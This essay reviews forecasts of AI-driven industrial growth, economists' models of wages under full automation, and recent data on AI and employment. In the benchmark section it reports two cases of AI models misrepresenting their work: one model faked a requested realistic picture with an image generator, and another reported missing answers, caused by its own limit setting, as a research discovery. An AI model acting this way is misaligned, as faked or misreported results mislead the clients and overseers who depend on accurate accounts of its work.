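Suppose an economy has only one industry, which makes 100 units of machinery a year. It uses up 40 as materials and needs 10 for replacements, leaving 50 for expansion. If producing 100 units a year takes machines worth 80 units, the industry can grow at a rate of 50/80, or 0.625 a year, and double in about 1.1 years. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be no workers to run the new machines.

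Binder's longer version, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses slightly fewer industries and adds complications one at a time. These are his results for factories that run day and night, with normal stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
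| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Also construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Also consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

At present working hours, the economy in the last case would take three years to double. The essay's headline figure of one doubling a year therefore holds only if almost everything is reinvested. Binder also says there that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. This matches a ten-month doubling time at full reinvestment, before construction delays and costlier mining. Including both would raise the 20 months to about 28.

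The essay also understates how much the cost of robots and chips matters. Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, but in the longer version it cuts the growth rate by about 40%, lengthening the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. The tenfold case also shows roughly what would happen if robots wore out much sooner than he expects. Even then, physical output would grow far faster than it does now, when it takes decades to double. Running out of oil would have a similar effect, since an economy powered by nuclear plants, or by solar panels with batteries, would take about a year and a half to double.

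These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of construction, machinery and metals. Growth would take longer starting from today's economy, which also includes shops and offices. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* estimates that energy output, his best single measure of the economy's size, would double in about four years and again in about two more. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom, because higher prices would bring idle plants back into use.

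Nearly all of this depends on machines being able to do every essential job. Binder argues that an AI able to do all remote work, including animation and mechanical engineering, would already have the spatial reasoning and quick control that a robot needs. Lee and Newman reject this step because a robot also needs a capable, durable body. The input-output tables can't settle the matter because they record how much a chip factory spends on chemicals and equipment, but not what its technicians know. Binder accepts that forecasts of slow growth may be right if full automation never happens, but regards that as "a claim about technology rather than economics". His work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is, as a reader noted when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder.

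Growth on this scale also doesn't require machines to be self-sufficient. Binder argues that people could move from other work to the tasks that resist automation, and that output could grow enormously in the meantime. Such an economy would still stop if those people stopped working.

### People as the first robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches similar growth rates but starts with human labour. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, expects AI to automate thinking before physical work, so in the first stage AI directs human workers through phones or wearable cameras and corrects them as they go. In the second stage, robot factories build more robot factories. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things very quickly.

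Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive, better-run companies might triple output, and office workers who moved to manual jobs might double the manual workforce. The product of these factors is twelve, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

The estimate is probably too high. Part of running a company well is having productive workers, so multiplying the two counts some of the same gain twice. Doubling the workforce also doesn't double output unless machines and materials double too, and a former accountant with an earpiece may not match an experienced bricklayer for a long time. Even a threefold gain would be enormous, though, and would need no progress in robotics.

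For the second stage, Forethought uses two methods to estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year. The first starts with American factories, which each year produce output worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which Forethought shortens because AI could run factories better and through the night. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because building new factories quickly is expensive, then shortens it to about a year because AI would make design and management cheaper.

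Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest the first method, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. Forethought also calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, until the number of machines doubles in days or weeks. Its evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that physics allows things with brains to reproduce quickly, but the machines would also have to build power stations, which animals don't. Cotra also takes seriously a route that relies on tiny self-replicating machines, which she thinks could come before good humanoid robots. She imagines superintelligent systems inventing them, so AI at the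 average human level couldn't take this route.

The stage in which AI directs people suits average-level AI better than the other stages, though someone would still have to work out the improvements. It would also leave AI and its owners dependent on the workers, who might agree to wear a camera and an earpiece for good pay but could later stop wearing them. Forethought notes that the speed of this stage would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapted.

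## Whether people could still earn a living wage

Workers who took instructions from an AI through an earpiece would have jobs, but those jobs might not pay enough to live on. The lowest wage on which a person can stay alive is called the subsistence wage. Several economists have asked what would happen to wages if AI and robots could do every kind of work. Their answers range from wages that rise forever to wages too low to buy food, depending mostly on a few assumptions.

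### Hiring people because AI has better uses

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway to free up time for deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing because he gives up less by doing it than the venture capitalist would.

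Owners of AI would face a similar choice because compute is limited. In Smith's example, an hour's appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The compute needed for an AI appointment could produce either $1,000 of medical care or $2,000 of electrical engineering. The total is $2,200 if the doctor sees the patient while the AI does the engineering, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient. So the doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times as good at it. Smith adds that customers who had become very rich through AI might pay her far more than they do now.

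Her pay depends on compute staying scarce, though. Suppose companies build data centres until the compute for an AI appointment is worth only $500 in its best other use. The appointment would then cost $500. An hour with the human doctor does a fifth as much good, so patients would have no reason to pay her more than $100 for it. If the price of the compute fell to $50, she could charge at most $10 an hour. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she couldn't live on that wage.

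Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, gives a general formula for this limit:

wage ceiling = λ × *k* × *r*

Here λ is the hours of AI work that one hour of human work can replace, *k* is the compute needed for an hour of AI work, and *r* is the rental price of compute. Zhu took $2 an hour as the rent for an H100 chip and assumed that a leading model needs one such chip to match a skilled office worker. A person exactly as productive as the AI could then earn at most $2 an hour. Other plausible values gave ceilings between $1 and $10, or 20 cents or less for simple jobs that a small model can do. These figures are illustrative and apply only where AI can fully replace the person. Zhu's main example is a junior paralegal who reviews contracts. Paralegals still earn far more than $10 an hour, presumably because AI can't yet do their whole job.

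Some people object to Smith that compute will become extremely cheap. He replies that abundant AI would make society richer and richer people would want more from AI, so compute would always have some other valuable use. This is a good reason to think that compute will never be free. But if better software halves the compute needed for an hour of work, the ceiling on the wage also halves, even if chip rents stay the same.

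People with an ability that AI lacks could earn more. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth what it costs to rent one machine, but someone who is better at coordinating a team can be worth more, even if the AI far exceeds them at everything else. One simulation has ten productive workers for every good coordinator. As the AI improves, the productive workers lose their jobs and the coordinators move to teams of AIs, although the coordinators' wages also fall.

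A shortage of compute also protects people only if it doesn't lead to a shortage of things they need. AI uses energy and land, and its owners could outbid ordinary families for both. When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that his argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips or a law restricting data centres. He thinks chips may stay hard to make, since the cost of a new chip factory has tended to double every four years.

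Steve Newman had already pressed Noah Smith on this point. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he argued that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is very capable. In the textbook example of a venture capitalist and a secretary, for instance, nobody can use the secretary's food to make another venture capitalist. Newman (2024) published their subsequent emails in *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked why anyone who cared only about increasing wealth would feed human workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith replied that it depends on the technology, and that a limit on electricity for data centres would be enough to protect human jobs. They agreed that without a natural limit, a legal limit or some sharing of wealth, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace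 every human skill.

A legal limit would have to keep AI scarce, which is harder than keeping the number of chips fixed. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that a fixed stock of compute keeps earning high rents only while users want more work from it than it can do. If more efficient software let the same chips meet all of that demand, rents would fall, and so would the wages of anyone competing with AI.

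Korinek's simpler objection, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), is that comparative advantage means both sides gain from trading but doesn't determine how much each side gets or whether its share will shrink. His example is the horse, which still has a comparative advantage over people in some tasks but lost most of its economic value to the engine.

### What happened to horses

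Horses remained in demand through many new technologies before the internal combustion engine replaced them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that a horse could pull fifty times as much along a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses didn't collapse, because cheaper transport led people to ship more goods. Railways did destroy long-distance coaching. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But rail passengers and freight also needed local transport, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone arguing in 1900 that new machines always create more work for horses would have had plenty of evidence.

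Cars, trucks and tractors could do nearly all of a horse's jobs. The US horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

The essay uses a simplified farm to show why comparative advantage didn't help horses. A tractor can plough five acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles of goods (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, because it gives up five ton-miles of haulage to plough an acre, while the tractor gives up ten. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul ten more ton-miles. But if that haulage earns the farmer $1 and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Hay prices fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this didn't save horses, probably because stables, vets and the farmer's time got no cheaper.

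*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, thinks people are in a much better position than horses were. In his view, engines beat horses by about the same factor at every job, but AI's advantage over people varies enormously from task to task, which leaves people room to specialise. He also thinks that people, unlike horses, can use new tools, and that because people own the AI, they will spend much of the new wealth on things that other people make or do.

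Specialising protects people less than it seems to. In the simplified farm, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at one job and ten times as good at the other, and the horse isn't worth feeding even if it specialises in the first job. Tabarrok himself accepts that people could produce more and earn less if AI made their products cheap enough. Tools are a better reason for optimism, since they are largely why farmers can earn a living even though food is cheap. But an AI that can drive a tractor can use it to produce more too. The ability to own things may be the most important difference between people and horses, but it helps only people who own something, whether or not they work.

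Tabarrok also says his argument would fail if AI stopped getting smarter while robotics made great progress. Fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence could then take many jobs without speeding up technology or creating much new wealth. He considers this unlikely, but it is close to what would happen if AI stayed at the average human level and acquired good robot bodies. Average AI could therefore be worse for wages than far more capable AI.

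### Restrepo's economy, in which nobody is missed

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero but wages do not. The total amount of any one kind of work is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / α,

where *L* is the number of hours people spend on it, *Q* is the compute that AI uses for it, and α is the compute needed to match one human hour. If an hour of bookkeeping takes ten units of compute, three hours from a person and 50 units of compute together give eight hours of bookkeeping. Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every kind of work, however large it may be.

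He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs in order to keep growing, and he suggests energy, food, delivery and national security as examples. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and design, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

AI would eventually do all bottleneck work, meaning the work that economic growth depends on. For example, if people alone ran the power stations while AI did everything else, factories would multiply but the supply of electricity would stay fixed. The price of electricity would rise until owners of compute found it worthwhile to move some of it into power generation. People might keep some supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on, but only because it paid too little to justify using compute.

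Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, labour and compute simply add up. Leaving aside supplementary work, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*).

As before, *Q* is the economy's compute and *H* is the compute needed to replicate its workforce. *A* is the output from one unit of compute. If *A* is 2, *H* is 100 and *Q* is 900, output is 2,000 and workers earn 200 of it, or 10%. If *Q* grows to 9,900, output reaches 20,000, but workers still earn 200, which is now 1%. Unlike additional machines before AGI, the extra compute doesn't make each worker more valuable, and if everyone stayed at home, output would fall by only 1%.

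Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a region without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce what they produced before. In an efficient economy, no such move can increase total output, so the workers must already be adding at least that much where they are, and in competitive markets they earn what they add.

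Restrepo's result applies only to total wages, so one group of workers could still lose a great deal. It compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power at all, not with today's economy. It also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If AI companies bid up the prices that the region without AI had to pay for land and energy, its workers might not be able to go back to their old way of life. Restrepo acknowledges this, and adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That rise would help landowners more than tenants.

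The model gives no date for any of this. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so eight billion brains perform between 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>27</sup>, against about 10<sup>21</sup> for the world's computers. By these figures *Q* is so small compared with *H* that the upper limit on labour's share is still above 99.99%. Compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match *H*, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year, or 33 to 46 if it doubled every two years. Labour could still get half of all income at that point. But an AI may need far less compute than a brain to do the same job. With Karnofsky's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, about ten doublings would be enough. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup> operations per second,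 which would be enough for labour's share to approach zero but doesn't determine how soon it would.

If a shortage of compute limits AI, it takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful and software is the limit, each new ability spreads immediately, and wages for a group of workers drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

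In their published comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers much less certain than he does. They cite research showing that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also object to his assumption that doubling compute and labour doubles output (constant returns to scale), because shortages of rare earths and other materials could prevent this. And workers might not receive the value of what they add if the shareholders of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

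They also criticise Restrepo for assuming that compute will keep growing. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the late 1990s to 4% between 2015 and 2018, so further growth may depend on spending ever more money. Their evidence that AI itself might progress slowly has held up less well. They cited ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI had scored 16% and the average person 62%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

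### How wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett was more pessimistic in a January 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He guessed that wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and about a two in three chance within 100.

He used a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*<sup>a</sup> × *K*<sup>b</sup> × *W*<sup>c</sup>, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

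*A* now stands for the level of technology. *L* is labour, including AI that can replace people, and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. *W* is land, or any other essential resource that investment can't increase. A worker earns what one more unit of labour would add to output, which is *a* × *Y* / *L*.

If *a* is 0.6, AI makes the labour supply ten times as large, and nothing else changes, output rises about fourfold. But ten times as many workers share labour's part of that output, so the wage falls to about 40% of what it was. Barnett thinks something like this could happen soon after AGI, because the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

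Investment in capital would reverse most of the fall in wages. If *b* is 0.35, *c* is 0.05, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage falls to about 71% of its old level, and a 41% improvement in technology would restore it. Without any such improvement, labour and capital would have to grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> to cut the wage to a tenth of its old level. If land matters this little, starvation wages seem very unlikely.

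However, people can't live without food and housing, which both need land. In the same example, total output rises about 700-fold while the amount of land stays fixed, so the rent on an acre also rises about 700-fold. A day's pay would rent only a thousandth as much land as before. Someone earning 71% of the old wage could therefore afford most manufactured goods but not a home or the land that grew their food. Better farming would reduce the land they needed, but it would have to improve enormously. Duvenaud described this danger, and Barnett also imagines computers competing with crops for land.

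He expects new technology to keep wages up for many years after AGI, but not for ever, because productivity can't keep growing indefinitely. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs out, every additional AI makes land and energy scarcer, and wages fall. Before the Industrial Revolution, famine kept wages from staying below subsistence, because when workers died, the survivors' labour became more valuable. AI would remove this limit, since more AIs could replace the people who died. The lowest possible wage would then be the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

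Barnett's model doesn't contain any dates, so his estimate of a one in three chance within 20 years is his own judgement. The limits of technology do little to justify it, because the economy is nowhere near them. The estimate makes sense only if AI workers might multiply much faster than the factories and roads they need, and faster than technology could compensate. He also allowed for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people and managers who don't yet trust AI, which could all keep wages up for a while.

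### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the years before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by complexity and assume machines take over the simplest ones first. Automation pushes workers into the tasks that remain, which lowers their pay. Investment provides more machines for the automated tasks, which makes human labor scarce again and raises pay.

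For example, in an economy of 100 tasks with their starting values, machines do 61 tasks, and there are 460 units of capital and 100 units of labour. Each automated task gets about 7.5 units of capital and each human task only about 2.6 units of labour, so labour is scarce and earns a good wage. If machines took over 82 tasks without any new investment, every task would get about 5.6 units of capital or labour. Labour would no longer be scarce, and a unit of it would earn no more than a unit of capital. In the model, the wage would then be a little over a third of its starting level, although 18 tasks would still need people.

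They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
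| Bout of automation | Much of the work very soon, but a long tail of tasks still needs people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. If some tasks always need people, automation can be rapid without harming workers. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages grow fastest when that rate is 9%. Smith, who recommends the paper, observes that the outcome is good or bad depending on whether a few tasks remain that only people can do.

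The AGI scenarios are not a reliable guide to how far wages would fall. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Phil Trammell points out that Korinek and Suh started from a formula that fits today's economy and adjusted it so that capital could fully replace labour. There are many ways to make that adjustment, and they can give almost any final wage. Trammell writes that Korinek confirmed to him that there was no particular reason to choose the one in the paper. The more reliable result is that wages would no longer rise with output.

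In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for a tenth of output. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. In another extension, AI also automates research, and technology improves so quickly that wages rise without limit. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger. A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but the country would eventually give up nearly all the output it could have had.

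The version of the model with unequal workers is the most relevant to AI at the average human level. Workers whose skills fall below what machines can do are paid only what a machine doing the same work would cost, while more skilled workers become scarcer and earn more. If AI improved until it matched the median worker and then stopped, about half the workforce would be in each group. The average wage could then rise even though half of all workers became much poorer.

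### Which assumptions decide the wage

Trammell shows that much of the disagreement comes from two assumptions. One is whether AI and people are interchangeable or still make each other somewhat more productive. The other is what happens to output when the economy doubles both its labour and its capital. His results for wages under full automation are:

| If labour and capital both double | AI and people still help each other somewhat | AI and people are interchangeable |
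|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles, because land or materials are scarce | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Output doubles | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| Output more than doubles | Rise | Rise |

One of Trammell's formulas shows how wages can rise even though machines could produce everything alone. In its simplest form, it is

*Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)<sup>2</sup>.

With one unit of labour and one of capital, output is 4 and the wage is 2. With 100 units of capital, output is 121 and the wage is 11. Labour's share of income falls from 50% to 9%, but workers earn more than five times as much.

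Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But their data are a poor guide to an economy that doesn't need people at all, because they come from economies that needed people for many tasks.

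Barnett's long-run forecast assumes that AI and people are interchangeable and that land is scarce, the one combination that reliably lowers wages. Tabarrok rejects the first assumption because even workers with and without college degrees are not fully interchangeable, and AI differs from people far more than those workers differ from each other. Trammell doubts that scarcity matters much at present, because only a small share of total income goes to natural resources. That could change in an economy a thousand times larger.

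Wages also depend on which machines investors choose to build. A lorry driver needs a lorry with a cab, and a surgeon needs instruments that fit a human hand. If factories run entirely by robots become much more profitable, investors may stop paying for equipment that people can use. Trammell shows that wages can then fall even if doubling all inputs doubles output and people still add something that robots can't. In the comments on the essay about horses, the essayist works out a similar example. Wages hold steady only if the technology that helps human workers improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If robots improved by 12% a year, human tools would need to improve by 4%, and the essayist doubts that they would, because they usually improve by only 1 or 2%.

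Even very low wages would not necessarily make people poor. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare despite his forecast, because people could live on investments, public payments or charity. Trammell expects that most people's income will eventually come from investments or redistribution even if wages stay high.

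## What employment and adoption data show so far

The forecasts of falling wages concern AI that can do most or all human work. Today's AI can't, but in the four years businesses have had access to it, they have used it to replace workers on a small scale, mostly in customer service, freelance work and entry-level jobs. Researchers agree less about why the effect is still small, or whether it will stay that way.

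### Tests on whole pieces of work

Most AI benchmarks consist of short questions, but two newer ones use complete pieces of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects included 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

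In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gain came from a more generous test. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The new scores are fair because a client could do the same, but they overstate how fast the models themselves improved.

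Most of the early failures were obvious. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 46% of failed projects were of poor, often amateur quality, and 36% were incomplete. Some later failures were harder to spot. When a client asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and then faked the picture with an image generator.

OpenAI's own test, *GDPval*, gives a very different impression. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their real work. Other professionals then compared the AI's result with a human expert's without being told which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval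 score for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as a professional on 85% of GDPval tasks but only 6% of Remote Labor Index projects. The gap probably has more to do with the kind of work than with the length of the projects, since the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. GDPval leans towards documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require skilled use of design, video or audio software. GDPval also gives the AI all the background it needs and leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, whereas in an ordinary job, finding out what the boss or client wants can take up much of the day. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less background, the AI did worse.

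Neither test compares AI with an average person. The freelancers had each worked more than 2,300 hours on Upwork, and a median adult would almost certainly fail to make a 3D model of an engagement ring. AI could therefore be far better than the average person at every project in the index and still not replace anyone who does such projects for a living.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged AI models' work by the standards Epoch AI sets for its own staff. The best models met 65% of the requirements on an average task, which still counts as a failure because a person has to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was testing. But Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually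 got it right the first time. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

### Layoffs and unemployment

*BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that the US unemployment rate was 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, which is not far below normal. In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, Baker (2026) estimates that with almost no net immigration the economy normally adds only 30,000 to 60,000 jobs a month, out of about 160 million. He sees limited evidence of any effect from AI.

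Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies themselves attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss each month.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts attributed to AI. The count leaves out companies that stopped hiring or didn't replace people who left. It may also include layoffs that AI didn't cause, because a company that blames AI can seem modern instead of troubled. Some companies have cut staff to pay for AI, whether or not it can do the work. The monthly figures also swing too much to track what AI can do. They fell 97%, from 38,579 cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, while AI models were improving.

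Goldman Sachs also estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month. That effect is too small to detect in the national payroll figures, which have a margin of error of over 100,000 jobs a month. AI has also created work. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

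### Call centres and freelancers

Call centres should be among the first places to show an effect, since chatbots answer questions and the work is easy to measure. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such fall in any earlier quarter since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow in step with other office work. After ChatGPT appeared, they stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, so a general slowdown doesn't explain the difference.

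Most of the people who left did not move to better jobs. Half of those who changed jobs in these countries went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher.

Figures from the Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call-centre staff, appear to contradict this. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The two sets of figures cover different periods, and the Philippine one includes more kinds of work. Companies may also have moved jobs there from richer countries, where Revelio Labs found that the decline began. AI might even encourage such moves, because countries can trade labour more easily when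 software handles the language, as Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026). But moving jobs between countries doesn't reduce the world total, so something else must have caused the global decline.

The Straits Times also cites a study in which support staff with AI assistance solved 15% more problems an hour. Call centres would need 13% fewer staff if they all made that gain and the number of problems stayed the same. The actual fall in staff is less than half that. Either many centres haven't made the gain yet, or cheaper service has led to more calls.

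Clients can drop a freelancer without notice or severance pay, so replacement should show up early in freelance work too. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA examined 2.26 million Upwork contracts. Demand fell by about 7% in the work most exposed to AI. Clients in those fields also began to give less weight to education, experience and ratings, and more to price. That makes sense if AI lets a cheap beginner produce work close to an expert's. The study ended in March 2026, when the best agents could complete only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI can evidently take some work from people well before it can do whole projects to a professional standard, perhaps because clients use it to do the simplest jobs themselves. Other demand has grown, however. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*,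 a study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, uses monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compares employment in the most and least exposed occupations. To allow for companies that were simply doing badly, it compares workers within the same company in the same month.

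After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. For example, if a hospital group had 100 young programmers and 100 young care assistants in 2022 and now has 95 and 109, employment of programmers has fallen by about 13% relative to care assistants, although only five programming jobs have gone. Older workers in the exposed occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

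An update in August 2026 extended the data to June. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) puts the shortfall at about 19%. The Straits Times reports that it came largely from weaker hiring, which a count of layoffs would miss. It would also have little effect on unemployment figures. If three million people of that age would otherwise have held exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall would be 570,000 people, or about 0.4% of American workers, and many of them will have found other jobs.

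Whether AI caused the shortfall is less certain. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law that year made software development more expensive. Job advertisements for programmers began to fall months before ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within a company removes the effect of problems that hit all its staff equally, but a company under pressure may cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe their figures as early and descriptive, not as proof of cause.

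Other researchers have found little or no effect on jobs. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times. A review by the International Labour Organization that month also concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official employment records for 25,000 workers in exposed occupations. They ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1%, but their data ended in 2024, before AI agents were very useful.

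These results are compatible, since an effect confined to beginners in some occupations can disappear in an average across all workers. The explanation based on interest rates has also become weaker, because the gap for young workers seems to have widened since the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024. AI probably explains part of the gap, though nobody has convincingly measured how much.

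AI may make it harder for experienced workers to find a new job, as well as for beginners to find their first. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over do worst.

### Who uses AI, and who gets the income

About 25% of American workplaces now use AI in some part of their business, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reports. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In the same survey, 28.2% of workplaces expect to be using AI within six months. If use kept growing at the rate this implies, three-quarters of workplaces would have it in about eight years. But companies have lately underestimated how much they would use AI, and current use is 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier.

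The survey counts a workplace where the manager asks a chatbot to tidy up an email the same way as one that has handed its accounts over to AI, so its results are weak evidence about replacement. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs also compared industries and found that those using AI more had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. But technology companies are among the heaviest users and have had other troubles since 2022, so the pattern doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

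Labour's share of income should eventually fall if AI replaces people on a large scale. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share at 53.8% for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. But it was above 60% in 2000, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT's release. The AI boom could also push the share down without replacing anyone, because chip companies make large profits with relatively few employees.

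### Three explanations for small effects

One explanation is slow diffusion, meaning that AI can already change a great deal of work but companies are slow to reorganise around it. A second is lasting complementarity, meaning that AI makes people more productive at the parts of their jobs it can't do, so employers keep wanting them. A third is that AI is not yet capable enough for replacing people to be profitable.

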